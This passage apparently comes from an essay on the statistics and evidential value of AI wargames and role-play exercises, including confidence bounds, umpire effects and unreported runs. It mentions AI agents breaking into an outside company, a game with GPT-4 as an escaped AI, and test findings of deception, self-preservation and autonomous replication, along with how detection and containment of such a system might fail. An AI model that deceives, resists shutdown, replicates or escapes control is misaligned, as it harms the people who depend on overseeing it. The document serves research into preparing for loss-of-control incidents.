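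If an outcome has probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance that it occurs in all of them is pⁿ. The usual exact 95 per cent confidence interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its lower bound is the value of p that makes pⁿ equal to 0.025. For four runs this is about 40 per cent, because 0.4⁴ is roughly 0.025. For 24 runs the bound is 86 per cent, and for 43 it is 92 per cent.

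Even if four runs all end the same way, that outcome could therefore still be one that occurs less than half of the time. The table applies this calculation to AI exercises with a reported number of runs. The last column is hypothetical, since most of these exercises did not end the same way every time.

| Exercise | Format | Runs | Who adjudicated | What the organisers published | Lower bound if every run agreed |
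|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, early games | Free | More than 30 | Facilitator | Method and topics, in Avin and colleagues | At least 88% |
| Intelligence Rising, online version | Semi-rigid | 43 | Three designers, with rules for research | Review of recurring events | 92% |
| AI Futures exercise | Mostly free | More than 30 | Facilitator from the team | A one-paragraph summary | At least 88% |
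| Game with GPT-4 as an escaped AI | Matrix | 1 | Players' arguments and dice | Transcript | 2.5% |
| Robot Insurgency | Scripted | 4 | Nobody | Report by Smith and colleagues | 40% |
| Two Moonshots | Scripted | 6 | Nobody | Report by Predd and colleagues | 54% |
| Viral Uplift | Scripted | 10 | Nobody | Report by Shenk and colleagues | 69% |
| FlowGPT | Scripted | 3 | Nobody | Report by Shamir and colleagues | 29% |
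| Epstein's Hugging Face exercise | Semi-rigid and free | 9 | Language models | How often rulings changed | 66% |

Of these, only the AI Futures exercise seems to lack a published account of how its outcomes are decided. Other organisations have held similar events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where participants had to deal with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Facilitators led breakout groups during the exercise.

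The bounds in the table overstate how much the runs show if the runs share an umpire. If half of all qualified umpires would rule that a shutdown plan always fails, and the other half would let it succeed half the time, the plan would fail in 75 per cent of games on average. If an organiser picks a new umpire at random for each of 24 games, the chance that the plan fails every time is about 0.1 per cent (0.75²⁴). If one umpire runs all 24, the chance is about 50 per cent. With three umpires running eight games each, it is about 13 per cent.

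An organiser who saw 24 failures would calculate a lower bound of 86 per cent in each case, although the true figure is 75 per cent. With a single umpire, this mistake would happen half the time. The organiser could reduce that risk by using more umpires, but not by running more games.

A rule table fixes the same judgements for every game, so however often the designers play, they test only one of the tables that reasonable people might have written. The CSIS team dealt with this by changing assumptions between its 24 runs, but that left only three runs of the base scenario. Three identical results would have given a lower bound of 29 per cent on the probability of that result.

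Runs can also be less independent of each other when their players share a background. Most Intelligence Rising games included people from AI development or governance. If these players had read the same books about AI races, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who hadn't.

Readers also need to know how many runs went unreported. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the centre's total in the hundreds, while the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and FlowGPT cover 23 runs between them. Nothing suggests that RAND picked the runs that agreed with each other. Writing up every session would take a lot of work, but a short list of all the sessions, with the scenario and main recommendation of each, would let readers check for such selection.

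### What role-play has predicted

The best evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from experiments on conflicts by Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and others. According to Avin and colleagues, both experts and novices were very poor at forecasting the decisions when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles of the parties and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones much more often.

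Avin and colleagues explain that even an expert working alone cannot easily think through how several people with conflicting goals will react to each other. Schelling had made a similar argument for crisis games, but without measurements to support it. The experiments suggest that his argument applies to more than misunderstandings, and that interaction can improve a forecast as well as produce surprises.

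Avin and colleagues list conditions under which other researchers recommend role-play: several complex organisations interact, their options are unclear, they are in conflict, and large changes are likely. A race to build advanced AI seems to meet these conditions. However, they mostly describe situations in which other methods struggle, so meeting them does not show that role-play will be accurate.

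The researchers could score the groups because they knew what the real parties had decided. Nobody can yet score a group that has role-played the arrival of a superhuman AI system. The participants could also draw on their own experience as humans to play the parties. Someone who has never run a company still knows how it feels to be cheated or to fear losing face. That experience should help a group predict whether a president would call Beijing, but it may mislead the person playing the AI.

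Prediction errors also compound over a long game. If a group had a 60 per cent chance of predicting each decision correctly, given that it had got the earlier ones right, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of predicting four in a row. An umpire's rulings between those decisions would reduce the figure further. The experiments are therefore better evidence that role-play can forecast a government's next move than that it can forecast how a crisis will end.

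Roles can also distort judgment. Avin and colleagues cite a study by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people who saw the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. This supports Mouat's advice that players should step out of their roles before estimating the odds.

### Rulings with some evidence behind them

Some rulings in a game about advanced AI are less speculative than others. Before July 2026, an umpire might have refused to let AI agents break into an outside company during a game, but that refusal would be hard to defend after the Hugging Face incident.

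One incident shows that something can happen, but the umpire can't derive odds from it. To calculate a rate, the umpire would also need to know how often similar agents had a similar opportunity and either failed or did not try. One break-in in ten opportunities would justify very different odds from one in 10,000. Known incidents also exclude any that nobody noticed, so a table that used only known incidents to estimate how quickly people detect an AI system's activities would make detection look too easy.

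Tests of AI models can supply some of the missing opportunities, because testers know how many attempts they made. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. But it cautions that models may behave differently in tests, and that independent evaluators had done little to validate the detection methods. An umpire could start with a test result and then ask what would differ outside the laboratory, such as whether anyone was watching the network.

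There is less evidence about the authorities' side. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control and no clear thresholds for when a sign should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. An umpire has no precedent for how long detection would take, but the organisers can run the same game with detection after one day and after three weeks, and see whether the players' plans change.

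Evidence about people is easier to produce because the organisers can watch them directly. Girven describes RAND's reports as adding to a body of evidence about human reasoning, which fairly describes what a scripted exercise can provide.

There is no comparable evidence about the strategy of a superhuman system. Past incidents and tests involve weaker systems, and human players can only submit plans that humans can think of. An umpire may still be able to assess part of a player's plan. If the player's AI character hacks a power company through a particular software flaw, a security specialist can check whether the flaw exists and whether the company has fixed it.

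The authorities can therefore learn more from a human player's success than from a failure. If a player finds a plan that hostile specialists cannot fault, a more capable system could presumably find it too, and the authorities should deal with that weakness. Even if 43 players in a row fail to find such a plan, the authorities still don't know what the system would have tried.
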